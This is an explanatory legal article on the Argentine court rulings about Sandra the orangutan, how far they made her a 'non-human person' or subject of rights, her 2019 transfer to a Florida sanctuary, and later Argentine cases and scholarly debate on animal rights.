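# The Sandra the orangutan ruling as a precedent for nonhuman and AI personhood

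## What did the Buenos Aires courts say about Sandra in 2014 and 2015?

Sandra is an orangutan who lived in the Buenos Aires Zoo from 1994 to 2019. Her captivity led to several court cases, in which Argentine judges called her a "subject of rights" and a "non-human person", though their orders were much narrower than these phrases suggest. Animal advocates often cite the case as proof that the law can make nonhuman beings persons, and some writers extend the point to AI.

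*In landmark ruling, orangutan granted legal 'person' status in Argentina* (Barajas, 2014) gives Sandra's birthplace as the zoo in Rostock, Germany. She was born in 1986 to parents of Sumatran and Bornean stock, a cross possible only in captivity, although the 2014 court papers call her a Sumatran orangutan. The Buenos Aires zoo would fight the lawsuits, but its staff had thought about moving her well before any lawyer became involved. *Argentina Grants an Orangutan Human-Like Rights* (Scientific American) traced the idea of a sanctuary to an earlier zoo administration in 2012. The zoo's chief biologist, Adrian Sestelo, told Reuters that he had been working on a transfer for more than a year because the zoo wanted room for native species (*Captive orangutan has human right to freedom, Argentine court rules*, 2014).

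The Association of Officials and Lawyers for Animal Rights (AFADA) brought those lawsuits. *El diseño de un dispositivo de inclusión* (Carman and Berros, 2024), by an anthropologist and a legal scholar who interviewed many of the people involved, describes AFADA as a civil association in the province of Corrientes with a network of lawyers around the country. AFADA had already tried and failed to free a chimpanzee called Toti.

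A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. It need not be human, and companies are the usual example. Argentine lawyers use the term *sujeto de derecho* (subject of rights) for a holder of rights, as opposed to a thing that somebody owns. Shawn Thompson, a writer on orangutans who worked with AFADA, explained on his blog Intimate Ape that the Civil Code in force in 2014 had two relevant classes of person (*the strange court case of orangutan Sandra in Buenos Aires*, 2015). "Persons of visible existence" had bodies and, under article 51, "characteristic signs of humanity". "Persons of ideal existence" were incorporeal entities such as companies. The code had no class of non-human persons, and animals counted as movable property.

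### The habeas corpus case

AFADA first filed for habeas corpus, a court action that challenges the unlawful detention of a person. The *Ley de Procedimiento de Habeas Corpus* (Congreso de la Nación, 1984) allows the action against a public authority that restricts freedom of movement without a written order from a competent authority, or that unlawfully worsens the conditions of a detention. Anyone may file it on another's behalf, as AFADA did for Sandra. The choice also had some historical significance in Argentina, where, as Carman and Berros recall, habeas corpus was one of the last resorts of families looking for relatives who had disappeared under the last military dictatorship.

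AFADA's president, Pablo Buompadre, filed the petition in November 2014, with the constitutional lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez as counsel. AFADA called Sandra a slave of the zoo in a country that had turned against slavery in 1813. It argued that orangutans are like humans because they share more than 97 per cent of their genetic identity with us, keep up family ties, adopt orphans and mourn their dead. It also said that the species was close to extinction and that Sandra's health had declined so far that her life was in danger. It asked for her immediate transfer to a sanctuary at Sorocaba, in the Brazilian state of São Paulo.

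The investigating judge, Mónica Berdión de Crudo, rejected the petition because habeas corpus protects only human persons. But she also ordered an inquiry into whether the zoo was mistreating Sandra (MercoPress, *“Habeas corpus” does not apply to Sumatran orangutan in Buenos Aires zoo*, 2014), and that order turned out to matter more than the rejection.

Under the habeas corpus law, a judge who rejects a petition must send the decision for automatic review, and the appeal chamber has 24 hours to rule. The Cámara Nacional de Apelaciones en lo Criminal y Correccional reviewed the rejection of Sandra's petition in *Orangutana, Sandra* (2014), a judgment of about a page dated 14 November. Judges Ricardo Matías Pinto and Julio Marcelo Lucini gave a single reason why the action could not proceed. They wrote that Articles 51 and 52 of the Civil Code define a person as one who has characteristic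 signs of humanity and the capacity to acquire rights and contract obligations, and that an animal does not fit this definition.

The judges' argument is simple, and perhaps too quick. The two articles describe persons of visible existence, and the judges did not mention the code's other class of persons, which included companies and required no sign of humanity. They also made the wording slightly stricter, since article 52 speaks of acquiring rights *or* contracting obligations and the judges wrote "and". Still, nobody had argued that an orangutan belonged to the same class as companies, and the result was hard to fault on an ordinary reading of the code.

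### The sentence of December 2014

AFADA then took the case to the Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation, the highest court below the Supreme Court. On 18 December 2014, three judges of its second division decided the case in a ruling just over a page long. Mountain (2014) published the ruling in English as *Translation of Argentine Court Ruling* for the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that litigates for captive animals.

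The case became famous for one sentence by judges Alejandro Slokar and Angela Ledesma. They held that a dynamic rather than static interpretation of the law requires recognising the animal as a subject of rights, because non-human subjects hold rights, and that the courts with the proper jurisdiction must therefore protect them. (Mountain's translation renders *ámbito competencial correspondiente* as "corresponding jurisprudence", but the Spanish phrase refers to which court should deal with the matter.) The judges did not name any right that Sandra held. To support their conclusion, they cited two books by Eugenio Raúl Zaffaroni, a criminal lawyer and former Supreme Court judge, but no statute or earlier case.

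The cassation judges reproduced Zaffaroni's wording almost exactly, as Carman and Berros (2018) point out in *Ser o no ser un simio con derechos*, and added no considerations of their own. *Solicitud de Hábeas Corpus para la Orangután Sandra* (de Baggis, 2015) sets out the argument behind that wording. Criminal lawyers assume that every offence injures some protected interest, as theft injures property. Some jurists had said that cruelty to animals offends human feelings of pity. Zaffaroni replied that this cannot explain why cruelty is still a crime when the culprit carefully hides it. Others had said that cruelty damages the image of human beings as stewards of nature. He objected that a legislature could then criminalise almost anything that offends somebody's moral picture of humanity. He concluded that the interest belongs to the animal, as its own right not to be an object of human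 cruelty, and that accepting this requires accepting the animal as a subject of rights.

This is a serious argument about the purpose of cruelty laws, but it supports a right against cruelty, not a right to leave a zoo. Zaffaroni himself, while on the Supreme Court, had voted on procedural grounds against hearing AFADA's earlier petition for Toti.

The rest of the decision concerned jurisdiction. A prosecutor's office of the City of Buenos Aires was already gathering evidence on Sandra's treatment, and the cassation judges sent the matter to the city's criminal courts without ordering her release. They acted under Law 26.357, which had transferred some criminal matters from the national judiciary to the city courts. The third judge, Pedro David, joined his colleagues only on this point, so he reached the same result without the famous sentence. Lawyers call a statement that a court did not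 need for its result a dictum, and the Nonhuman Rights Project applied that label to the sentence after consulting Benito Aláez Corral, a Spanish professor of public law. He also explained that the city court could treat a case sent down under Law 26.357 as animal cruelty but could not issue a writ of habeas corpus.

The press reported the opposite. Within days, The Washington Times (2014) announced that Sandra would be released from the zoo, Barajas wrote that she could go to a sanctuary in Brazil, and Scientific American listed her new rights as "life, liberty and freedom from harm". Reuters, citing Argentine media, said the court had recognised her as a "non-human person" unlawfully deprived of freedom. The cassation judges never used that phrase, but AFADA had used it in its petition, and Thompson attributes its use in the press to AFADA's interpretation of the ruling.

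Specialists also got the ruling wrong. On 22 December the Nonhuman Rights Project published *Argentine Appeals Court Rules Orangutan Has Right to Habeas Corpus* by Mountain (2014), which promised to put the ruling before New York judges. Two days later the group's president, Wise (2014), corrected this in *Reviewing the Case of Sandra the Orangutan in Argentina*. He reported that none of the quotations in the media were in the decision, and that the court seemed to have issued no writ and ordered no move to a sanctuary. De Baggis criticized the decision's thin reasoning but still read it as giving Sandra, and by extension all great apes, rights to life, physical liberty and freedom from mistreatment. In May 2015, Suarez (2015) still wrote in *Case on rights of orangutan moving in Argentina court* that Sandra had won the right to leave the zoo.

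Meanwhile, the city's criminal courts took up the cruelty complaint, and on 29 April 2015 a judge admitted AFADA as a private complainant on Sandra's behalf. According to Pensamiento Civil (2015), the judge reasoned that Sandra is an *incapaz de hecho*, the Civil Code's term for someone who holds rights but can exercise them only through a representative, as a small child does. This was a bolder use of existing law than the cassation sentence, since it placed an orangutan in a category made for human beings and let AFADA act for her on that basis. But it settled only who could take part in the case. Carman and Berros found in 2018 that the court had still not decided whether the zoo's managers had committed any offence.

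### Judge Liberatori's ruling of October 2015

About three months after the cassation decision, AFADA and Gil Domínguez filed a second case, an amparo, which is a fast court action against acts or omissions that plainly violate constitutional or legal rights. According to Adre's *El amparo en la justicia argentina*, article 43 of the Constitution provides for the amparo, and a claimant can bring one against the state or a private party. The defendants were the city government, which owned Sandra, and the company that ran the zoo. The claimants claimed that Sandra, as a "non-human person", had three rights: freedom of movement, a right not to be property, and a right not to suffer physical or psychological harm. They argued that captivity and public display violated these rights even if the zoo fed her and avoided cruelty. They wanted her moved to a sanctuary chosen with an expert's help.

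The case went to Elena Liberatori, a judge of the city's administrative and tax courts who had been a lawyer for an animal protection group in the 1980s. The city objected that the claimants lacked standing (the right to bring a case), that there was no real legal controversy, and that animals are neither subjects of rights nor persons. An amparo should take days, but Liberatori took months over this one, with public hearings, an inspection of the enclosure, testimony from abroad over Skype and a panel of experts.

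Her judgment, *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2015), is dated 21 October 2015. She asked whether Sandra has rights, and is therefore a non-human subject of rights, and whether the court should free or move Sandra.

Liberatori began her analysis of Sandra's status by quoting the sentence from the cassation ruling. She saw no legal obstacle to reaching the same conclusion, "that the orangutan Sandra is a non-human person", and thus a subject of rights to whom humans have obligations. Her conclusion differed slightly from that of Slokar and Ledesma, who had written of non-human *subjects*, because she took the word "person" from a book by the Italian sociologist Valerio Pocar. She also treated their sentence as a holding on Sandra's status, without discussing whether the cassation court had needed it to decide the case. She did not answer the appeal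 chamber's argument from articles 51 and 52 of the old code, and worked from the new Civil and Commercial Code. Article 2 of the new code requires judges to interpret a law in light of its words and purposes, analogous laws, human rights treaties, and legal principles and values.

Liberatori's main statutory ground was Argentina's animal cruelty law, the Congreso de la Nación's *Ley Nacional 14.346* (1954). Article 1 punishes with fifteen days to a year in prison anyone who mistreats animals or makes them a "victim" of acts of cruelty. From the word "victim", she reasoned that the law protects the animal itself rather than an owner's property, so the animal holds that protection. She again relied on Zaffaroni, this time spelling out the argument. The move from "protected" to "holder of a right" is weak unless one accepts Zaffaroni's theory, because a legislature can protect something for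 its own sake without giving it rights. In 1954, "victim" may have been just the natural word for a beaten horse.

She then considered the limits on the city's rights as Sandra's owner. Since a 1968 reform, Argentine civil law has not protected the abusive exercise of a right, and article 10 of the new code requires judges to prevent the effects of such abuse and, where appropriate, to restore the earlier state of affairs. The city would therefore exceed its rights by keeping Sandra in conditions that defeated the aims of Law 14.346. This is the most conventional part of the judgment. The argument would hold equally if Sandra were legally a thing, because it restricts what an owner may do and does not require her to have any rights.

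Liberatori also appealed to sentience. France had amended its civil code earlier in 2015 to describe animals as sentient beings, and she thought this category was compatible with the Argentine code, which also divides the world into persons and goods. Respect for life and for the dignity of a living being could extend to Sandra by analogy. The French example supports her less than it seems to, because Carman and Berros place sentient beings halfway between animals as movable goods and nature as a bearer of rights, so a legislature can adopt the category without making any animal a subject of rights. Liberatori wrote that recognising Sandra as a non-human person left the division between persons and goods unchanged, but she did not explain whether Sandra now counted as a person or a good.

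To show that some animals already have rights of their own, she cited fourteen customs dogs that the Argentine tax agency had just "retired" with housing, food and health care at public expense. She also cited Peseta, a dog with fixed hours and holidays at a family court in Santiago de Chile. These examples probably show only that the dogs' employers treated them well. Ecuador's constitution, which gives nature a right to restoration, is a better example, though it states that right expressly.

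Liberatori drew on anthropology and sociology to argue at length that all classification is a social construction, including the legal classification of who can have rights. Societies once excluded indigenous peoples, Black people and women but later changed their categories, and they can do the same for animals. This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks that personhood is fixed by nature. It leaves open whether a judge or a legislature should make the change, and it gives no reason to stop at orangutans or at animals.

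Three orangutan specialists from abroad, Leif Cocks, Gary Shapiro and Shawn Thompson, gave evidence that orangutans are thinking, sentient and self-reflective, with emotions similar to those of humans. They said orangutans need privacy and space in three dimensions, and suffer when they lose freedom and choice. Carman and Berros note that none of the three had met Sandra. But two Buenos Aires specialists, the veterinarian Miguel Rivolta and the biologist Héctor Ferrari, had proposed changes to her enclosure, which the zoo made during the lawsuit. Liberatori took the changes as an implicit admission that the old conditions had been plainly unsuitable. She concluded that Sandra had a right to the best quality of life possible in her situation.

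Liberatori said that calling Sandra a non-human person must not lead to the "hasty" claim that Sandra has the rights of human persons. Sandra has her own rights, suited to the kind of animal she is. To illustrate this, Liberatori borrowed Ferrari's example that putting a dress on a dog is also a way of mistreating it.

The operative part, the closing section that contains a judgment's orders, granted the amparo in three points:

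1. It recognised Sandra as a "subject of rights" in accordance with Law 14.346 and with the civil code's rule that those responsible for her must not abuse their rights.
2. It instructed Rivolta, Ferrari and the zoo's director, Gabriel Aguado, to write a binding report on the measures that the city had to take.
3. It required the city to guarantee her an adequate habitat and the activities needed to preserve her cognitive abilities.

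The phrase "non-human person" appears in the court's reasoning but not in these orders. Even good summaries miss this distinction. The Animal Legal & Historical Center, in *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2015), gives the phrase as the holding, and Carman and Berros (2018) place it in the operative part. Liberatori did declare Sandra a subject of rights, but with the qualification that this was in accordance with two bodies of law that restrain human conduct. An appeal court revoked that status in 2016. Of the three rights that AFADA had claimed, only the right against harm has a clear counterpart in the orders.

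Liberatori did not order a transfer either. She wrote that deciding which conditions were best for Sandra went beyond the court's task, and she left that decision to the experts. In an interview with Carman and Berros, she said that declaring "free Sandra" would have been fireworks, and that the craftsman's work was much harder. Notife reported in *La orangutana Sandra es “sujeto de derechos”* that the sanctuary at Sorocaba had offered to take Sandra and to handle the journey and the veterinary checks, and that the city government, as her owner, would have to authorise the move.

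## What survived the appeal, and how did Sandra reach Florida?

Both sides appealed Liberatori's judgment. AFADA and Gil Domínguez complained that she had left the experts a question she could have answered herself. They thought the evidence already supported a move to Sorocaba or, failing that, new indoor and outdoor enclosures at the zoo. The city renewed its objections to the whole case and added that a judicial decision was not valid if its content depended on a future expert report. It also argued that animals are things, and that people's duty to protect them gives them no rights.

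Judges Mariana Díaz, Fabiana Schafrik de Núñez and Fernando Juan Lima of the city's administrative and tax appeal chamber decided both appeals on 14 June 2016 in *Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales* (2016). They revoked Liberatori's first two orders, on Sandra's status and the binding expert report, and confirmed only the third, on her habitat and activities.

### How the chamber avoided the question of status

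The judges followed a suggestion from the prosecutor. They wrote that, whatever one thought of the phrase "non-human person", nobody in the case disputed that Argentine law protects Sandra from mistreatment and cruelty, because she is "a being endowed with sensitivity". They cited Law 14.346, which treats causing unnecessary suffering as an act of cruelty, and article 27 of the city's constitution, which makes preventing cruelty to animals public policy. They noted that legal scholars disagree about whether animals are subjects of rights, and did not take a side. Every position argued before them implied that the zoo had to treat Sandra in a way suited to her welfare.

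This explains why the judges did not need order 1, but it does not fully explain why they struck it out, since they could have called it unnecessary and left it alone. They objected to order 2 because it left the extent of the city's obligations to the experts, so nobody could tell from the judgment what the city had to do. They gave no such reason for striking out order 1. They probably did not want to endorse a declaration on a disputed question when the result did not depend on it. The revocation removed the only order that had given Sandra a legal status. But the judges did not adopt the city's view that animals are things, so their decision is not authority for the claim that animals cannot hold rights.

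The judges had set Sandra's status aside, so they based the amparo on a right belonging to the inhabitants of Buenos Aires. The city's constitution treats the environment as a common heritage, and its article 14 lets any inhabitant bring an amparo over a collective right. Sandra belonged to a critically endangered species and lived in a city-owned zoo. The judges held that the right to have adequate living conditions guaranteed for such an animal was an indivisible collective good, which gave AFADA and Gil Domínguez standing.

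This is a much easier way into court than treating Sandra as a rights holder, as the judge in the cruelty case had done, but it may apply less widely. The judges mentioned both the endangered species and the public ownership without saying whether either was essential, so it is unclear how much the argument would help a privately owned animal that isn't endangered. The conservation argument is also a little strained for Sandra, because she is a hybrid and the experts in the case advised against putting her among wild orangutans.

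### The expert evidence on a move

The chamber refused to order a transfer to a sanctuary because no expert report had recommended one for Sandra. Rivolta and Ferrari had warned that a move would traumatize her twice, first through the journey and then through losing her existing relationships and having to form new ones. Even if she overcame both traumas, they said, the sanctuary's other orangutans might attack her, or she might live at the edge of the group or spend long periods locked up.

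The claimants' own specialists also had reservations about moving Sandra. Thompson had testified that one should not assume a sanctuary was the best option, and Shapiro had urged caution and mentioned alternatives. Aldo Giudice, a biologist the claimants had proposed, pointed to the risk of moving an animal that did not have routine medical checks.

The judges also gave weight to a failed stay at the zoo in Córdoba. Sandra went there at the end of 2007, and the staff had to separate her from the male in her enclosure. Rivolta and Ferrari concluded that she had found it hard to socialise with other orangutans and had become strongly attached to humans.

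The judges called this her only experience of a transfer, but she had moved from Rostock to a zoo in Gelsenkirchen before she came to Buenos Aires, according to DW's *Orangutan leaves Argentina zoo for new life* (2019). In *Sandra Dreams Forests*, a 2020 episode of the podcast Radio Ambulante, Casassus reports that the zoo's owners had earlier arranged visits between Sandra and a male called Max, eight hours away in Córdoba, and that she later shared an enclosure for about a year with her own offspring, Gembira. A keeper told Casassus that Sandra behaved towards Gembira as a companion, though not as a mother. One bad pairing in 2007 was therefore weak evidence of how she would get on at a sanctuary.

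The judges found that AFADA's claims about Sandra's "enormous sadness" in the zoo were based on press articles and that the technical reports did not support them. They accepted that her enclosure had been unsuitable when the lawsuit began. Since then the zoo had added climbing structures more than three metres high, raised platforms, nests and a circuit of ropes.

The judges refused to order Sandra's transfer to a particular sanctuary, holding that the reports did not prove the move was advisable. An English summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, which omits the revocation of her status, reports this as a finding that a transfer was not in her best interest. The difference matters because the judges also wrote that the city could still use its own powers to move her to a suitable place, provided it obtained scientific opinions first and guaranteed her welfare.

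Until then, the city had to keep her enclosure fit for an orangutan and explore whether she could have company under supervision. It also had to plan her activities, diet and clinical checks, set indicators of her welfare and emotional state, and measure her stress regularly and non-intrusively. These duties made order 3 much more detailed than it was in Liberatori's version.

### From the zoo's closure to the transfer order

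On 27 June 2016, less than two weeks after the judgment, the city announced that it would close the zoo within a year, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Argentina court case*. The chamber had not asked for the closure. The city took the site back from the private operator, renamed it the Ecoparque and, Casassus reports, began looking for new homes for more than 1,300 animals. Visitors could no longer go to Sandra's enclosure. The closure probably helped the case for a transfer at least as much as the judgment did, because the city was planning a park for native Argentine wildlife, where an orangutan had no obvious place.

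AFADA and Gil Domínguez went back to Liberatori, whose court had to check that the city complied. Her order of 29 September 2016, also titled *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales*, let them visit Sandra free of charge and bring specialists. It also required the Ecoparque to report every month on her enclosure, activities, welfare indicators and any health tests. Liberatori justified the broad visiting rights by saying that the chamber had called Sandra a "sentient being", though the chamber's wording was slightly different. She did not mention personhood or order a transfer.

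The evidence changed in 2017. La Voz de San Justo's *Sandra, la orangutana, inicia su viaje a Estados Unidos* reports that scientists watched Sandra for two months and concluded she was mildly depressed. Ferrari told the court that she was inactive for 57.48 per cent of the daytime and spent most of her time covered up on the rocks beside the glass. He feared she might begin to injure herself if this got worse, and said she needed to move somewhere larger. Ferrari had been one of the two experts who warned about the trauma of a transfer, so his change of view carries some weight. The observations also supplied the kind of evidence the chamber had found missing.

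Villarino, a member of Liberatori's court team, describes the next steps in *Sandra*. Ferrari and Giudice had compared Sandra's behaviour with that of other orangutans of her sex and age, and concluded that her enclosure kept her from behaving as orangutans normally do. They then drew up a list of standards from international protocols and used it to compare the proposed destinations. The Center for Great Apes in Wauchula, Florida, came out best among the candidates, which included Sorocaba and Rainfer, a centre in Spain.

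AFADA still wanted Sandra sent to Sorocaba. Liberatori rejected its request "momentarily" on 10 July 2017 because she thought the staff there had no experience with orangutans. Projeto GAP, an ally of AFADA, reported in *Argentine judge refuses to transfer orangutan Sandra to Great Apes Sanctuary* (2017) that AFADA appealed three days later, objecting that the Ecoparque had no orangutan specialist either. That was a fair complaint about leaving Sandra where she was, but it was a weak argument for choosing Sorocaba over a sanctuary that already kept about twenty orangutans. Projeto GAP did not report how the appeal ended.

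Liberatori signed the order for Florida on 28 December 2017, according to Casassus. Carman and Berros found that the city government and Gil Domínguez agreed to the choice of sanctuary, while AFADA dissented and was angry with the judge. The city paid for the move. In July 2019 AFADA again asked Liberatori to choose Brazil, where Sandra would have a shorter and cheaper journey, avoid months of quarantine and live with another female. Even so, AFADA's president, Buompadre, accepted that the Florida sanctuary was "appropriate for Sandra" (Projeto GAP, *Argentine activists ask judge to send orangutan Sandra to Brazil*, 2019). Liberatori kept to her decision. Notife's *Trasladan a la orangutana Sandra a un santuario en Florida* dates a further order for the transfer to 13 September 2019.

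Liberatori had ordered a transfer that the appeal chamber had declined to order, and her legal basis is not entirely clear. Villarino says the move carried out the 2015 ruling, which she says guaranteed Sandra the "greatest possible well-being", and does not mention the appeal. But order 3, the only order still in force, sets a lower standard, adequate conditions. One can defend the transfer as compliance with order 3, on the ground that new evidence showed the enclosure could not meet even that standard. One can also say that the city used the power the chamber had left it, under a judge's supervision. Neither explanation requires Sandra to be a person or a subject of rights.

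Because the city agreed to let Sandra go, no court had to decide whether a duty to provide a decent habitat can force an owner to give up an animal. If the city had refused, an appeal court might have had to. Villarino, Casassus, and Carman and Berros do not mention any higher court that ordered or approved the move to Florida.

The judgments do not support Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's statement that on 28 January 2015 a court ordered the city to move Sandra within a few months, either to Sorocaba or to the Center for Great Apes. The claimants were still asking for a transfer when they filed the amparo that March. Neither Liberatori's ruling nor the chamber's mentions an earlier transfer order, which the claimants would surely have relied on if they had won one. The mention of the Florida sanctuary suggests that somebody mixed later events into the account of early 2015.

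### The journey and Sandra's life since

The keepers spent more than a year and a half getting Sandra used to her transport crate, because long sedation could have harmed her breathing. Veterinary staff examined her under anaesthetic while members of the court watched through a window, and the vice-dean of the University of Buenos Aires veterinary faculty declared her fit to travel. She left on a commercial flight to Dallas on 26 September 2019, then travelled by road to the Sedgwick County Zoo in Kansas for about 40 days of quarantine. She reached Wauchula on 5 November.

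News reports presented Sandra's legal personhood as if it still stood. AP's *Orangutan granted 'personhood' settles into new Florida home* reported that Liberatori had declared her "legally not an animal, but a non-human person". CNN's *Sandra the orangutan, freed from a zoo after being granted 'personhood'* said the ruling gave her rights to life, freedom and protection from harm, and DW wrote of a "right to liberty". None of the three mentioned the appeal. The sanctuary's press release, published by Orangutan Republik as *Center for Great Apes Welcomes Sandra to the Sanctuary*, went further, saying her personhood had enabled the courts to move her.

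In Argentina, Notife and La Voz de San Justo did mention the appeal chamber, in nearly identical sentences. Both listed "non-human person", "subject of rights" and "sentient being", then referred to a "category" that the chamber had confirmed in June 2016. Read strictly, "category" may mean only "sentient being", which would make the claim roughly true, but most readers would take it to cover all three terms, including the status that the chamber had revoked.

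Sandra still lives in enclosures under human care, but she has far more choice than she had in Buenos Aires. The habitats are about ten to twelve metres high, and more than a mile of raised walkways lets the apes move between them and see others of their kind. Two days after Sandra arrived, her former keeper María Eugenia Dahdah visited and found her seven metres up, building a nest. AP reported that by her 34th birthday in February 2020, Sandra had befriended Jethro, a 31-year-old male. This suggests that the chamber's experts had been too pessimistic about how well she could get along with other orangutans.

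Shapiro, who had advised caution about a transfer in 2015, met Sandra for the first time in late June 2025. In *Meeting Sandra* (Shapiro, 2025), he describes her sitting calmly by a large fan with a blue plastic tub over her head, while Jethro rested in the shade nearby. He still called her "a person by Argentinian law".

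## Is the case a precedent, and what have other courts done with it?

A court must follow a binding precedent, but it may choose to follow a persuasive one if it finds it convincing. In common law countries such as the United States, a higher court's decision binds the courts below it only on points the higher court needed to decide. A court's remarks on other points, called dicta, are persuasive at most.

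Argentina has a civil law system, so judges work mainly from codes and statutes, and earlier rulings carry less formal weight. The Supreme Court expects lower courts to follow its decisions unless they have new arguments. The Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation can settle a disputed point for the courts beneath it through a plenary ruling by all its judges, but not through an ordinary ruling by one of its divisions. A first-instance judgment decides only the dispute between its parties.

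The 2014 ruling on Sandra came from three judges of one division, so its famous sentence would not have bound Liberatori even if the result had depended on it. Her court also belongs to the city's separate judiciary. AFADA and Gil Domínguez still argued as if the sentence had settled the matter. Adre quotes their claim that Sandra had stopped being an object of legal protection and now held "certain fundamental rights and human rights". Liberatori was more careful and used the ruling as persuasive authority, a "precedent" that allowed her conclusion but did not require it.

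The judge's own declaration has even less weight, because the appeal chamber revoked it in 2016. Other judges can still use her reasoning, as they might use a textbook, but they cannot properly cite the declaration as a decision still in force.

### Later cases in Argentina

Argentine judges soon began citing the cassation sentence. On 25 November 2015, five weeks after Liberatori's judgment, the city's criminal appeal chamber decided what should happen to sixty-eight dogs that a woman had kept at home without food or water. Muñiz (2016), in *Los animales ante la ley. De objetos y sujetos*, describes them as badly malnourished, crowded together and sick with untreated diseases. The trial judge had found the woman not criminally responsible because of her mental state, closed the case and ordered that the dogs be donated. Her defender wanted them returned to her, arguing that no court had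 convicted her and that the dogs were her property.

The chamber upheld the donation. The judges admitted that Argentina's new civil code had not followed the French and German codes in giving animals a special status. They quoted the cassation sentence to support the view that animals still have rights, as sentient beings, that differ from those of humans. The sentence gave the judges an authority that the civil code did not, but they didn't need it to decide the case. Muñiz, who agreed with the result, argues that they could have reached it by weighing the woman's property against the public interest in preventing cruelty. This seems right, especially as experts had reported that the woman was unable to look after living beings.

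The case of the chimpanzee Cecilia is a much better precedent than Sandra's for freeing an animal from a zoo. AFADA filed for habeas corpus on Cecilia's behalf in Mendoza province. According to Carman and Berros, her two companions had died in July 2014 and January 2015, leaving her alone in a concrete cage. The prosecutors objected that animals are things, that Cecilia belonged to the zoo, and that only humans have a right to freedom of movement. In November 2016 Judge Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus, declared Cecilia a non-human subject of rights, and ordered her transfer to Sorocaba, the Brazilian sanctuary that AFADA had wanted for Sandra. Cecilia has lived there since April 2017.

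Mauricio discussed Sandra's case by responding to one of its critics, the jurist Edgardo Saux, who had called the cassation ruling a narcissistic illusion that made animals involuntary actors in the theatre of human law. Mauricio replied that great apes are already in that theatre because of what they suffer, and that the law had given them the part of objects. This is a good answer to the complaint that animals do not belong in court at all, but it doesn't show that judges may make them legal subjects without the legislature.

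Mauricio granted Cecilia habeas corpus and ordered her transfer, but Sandra's case had provided no example of either. The cassation judges had not issued habeas corpus, and Liberatori had not yet ordered a transfer. Mauricio drew on expert evidence about chimpanzees' emotions and social lives, and on reports from provincial officials that a move to Brazil was feasible. Mauricio also called Cecilia part of the community's cultural heritage and said the community would keep a spiritual bond with her after she left the country. That argument fits awkwardly with the rest of the ruling, which treats Cecilia as a holder of rights, because heritage is usually something a community has.

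Carman and Berros note that Mauricio and Liberatori both describe themselves as animal advocates. The two judges' rulings are therefore weak evidence of how other Argentine judges would rule on the same facts.

Jaureguialzo's *Animales como sujetos de derecho*, a law student's case note, reports that AFADA sought habeas corpus for three chimpanzees in Buenos Aires in a December 2018 case, supported the request only with earlier cases, and lost. The judges agreed with the 2014 ruling in Sandra's case that animals should count as subjects of rights. But they would not treat chimpanzees as "persons" or "inhabitants" in the sense of the Constitution, so habeas corpus was the wrong action.

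Some of the city's criminal judges have gone further since then, at least in their language. In September 2021 a division of the criminal appeal chamber wrote that recognising animals as subjects of rights meant giving them fundamental rights similar to those of humans, which Liberatori had warned against. In the Robledo case of December 2021, a first-instance judge made an argument that does not depend on Sandra's case. Much like Liberatori, the judge argued from the word "victim" in Law 14.346, and added that one can be cruel only to a being that can suffer.

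Judge Carla Cavaliere cited both Sandra rulings in her Ledesma decision of 6 July 2022. In October 2019, police and city inspectors had found a puma cub about six months old tied up in the front garden of Diego Ledesma's house in Buenos Aires. The environmental prosecutor asked Cavaliere to declare the puma, named Lola Limón, a subject of rights. Cavaliere did so in the operative part of her decision. She also ordered Lola's "total liberty", free of any legal restriction, and in the next point gave permanent custody of her to the Ecoparque, the former zoo where Sandra had lived.

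These two orders are hard to reconcile unless "liberty" means only that the puma was free of Ledesma and the criminal case. Cavaliere supported the custody order with the wildlife conservation law, which makes the protection of native fauna a matter of public interest, and the criminal codes' provisions on seized property, so she needed the Sandra rulings only for the declaration of status. In Jaureguialzo's summary of her reasoning, she cited Liberatori's recognition of Sandra without mentioning that an appeal court had revoked it.

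Lola's declaration has a stronger formal standing than Sandra's because nobody appealed and it remains in force. But it has been tested less, since the prosecutor had asked for it and no higher court has had to consider whether it was right.

### The dispute among Argentine jurists

These judges mostly assumed that because the law protects animals, animals have rights. Argentine jurists have argued about that inference since the cassation ruling appeared. Almost all of them agree that the law should protect animals from cruelty, but they disagree about whether this protection gives animals rights or only imposes duties on people.

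Muñiz calls the step from legal protection to legal rights a logical leap. He points out that the law protects corpses, yet nobody concludes that a corpse is a person. Environmental laws likewise do not make rivers and plants holders of rights. He adds that the new civil code treats animals as property in many provisions, including those on marital property, hunting, swarms of bees and the use of herds. If the legislature had wanted to give animals rights, he argues, it would have said so and decided who should represent them.

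The Robledo judge's reasoning partly answers the objection. Cruelty laws exist because animals can suffer, and a corpse cannot, so the comparison leaves out the most important feature. The objection still holds without the comparison, because a legislature that cares about suffering can choose to act only through duties and penalties.

Other critics focus on what a rights holder must be able to do. According to Jaureguialzo, Rivera and Crovi, who wrote a standard work on civil law, think legal personality would have no clear effect for beings that can never express a will suited to legal acts. Zaffaroni had already answered this kind of objection, writing that some humans will never have language, yet nobody denies that they are subjects of rights.

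This exchange rests on an older disagreement about what a right is. On the interest theory, someone holds a right when their interest is the reason for another's duty. On the will theory, the holder must be able to control the duty, for example by enforcing or waiving it. Animals can hold rights on the interest theory but not on the will theory, which also has trouble explaining how infants have rights. Zaffaroni's reply is therefore strong against Rivera and Crovi, but weaker against Muñiz, whose main objection is that no Argentine statute grants the right.

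Fiorenza (2015), in *¿Pueden los animales ser reconocidos como sujetos de derecho?*, tries to explain why humans are different. He argues that the law recognises persons rather than creating them, and that all legal personality is based on humanity. On his account, companies qualify because they pursue lasting human purposes. He therefore avoids the mistake of thinking that only humans can be legal persons, but he assumes that legal personality must serve human ends, which the other side disputes. María de las Victorias González Silvano, whom Jaureguialzo cites on that side, replies that "person" means whatever the law defines it to mean. Her reply removes the conceptual obstacle but leaves the change to the legislature, as Muñiz would want.

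Sebastián Picasso asks who would represent animals, what property they would have, and how they could be subjects of rights while the law lets people buy, hunt, eat and experiment on them. He proposes an intermediate category that would take animals out of the ordinary rules for things without making them persons. The judge who admitted AFADA to Sandra's cruelty case had offered an answer to the first question by treating Sandra like a human who needs a representative. Nobody in these cases has answered the question about eating and experiments. A defender could say that animals hold only a narrow right against cruelty, which is compatible with many of those uses, but such a right would do little for an animal in a decent zoo.

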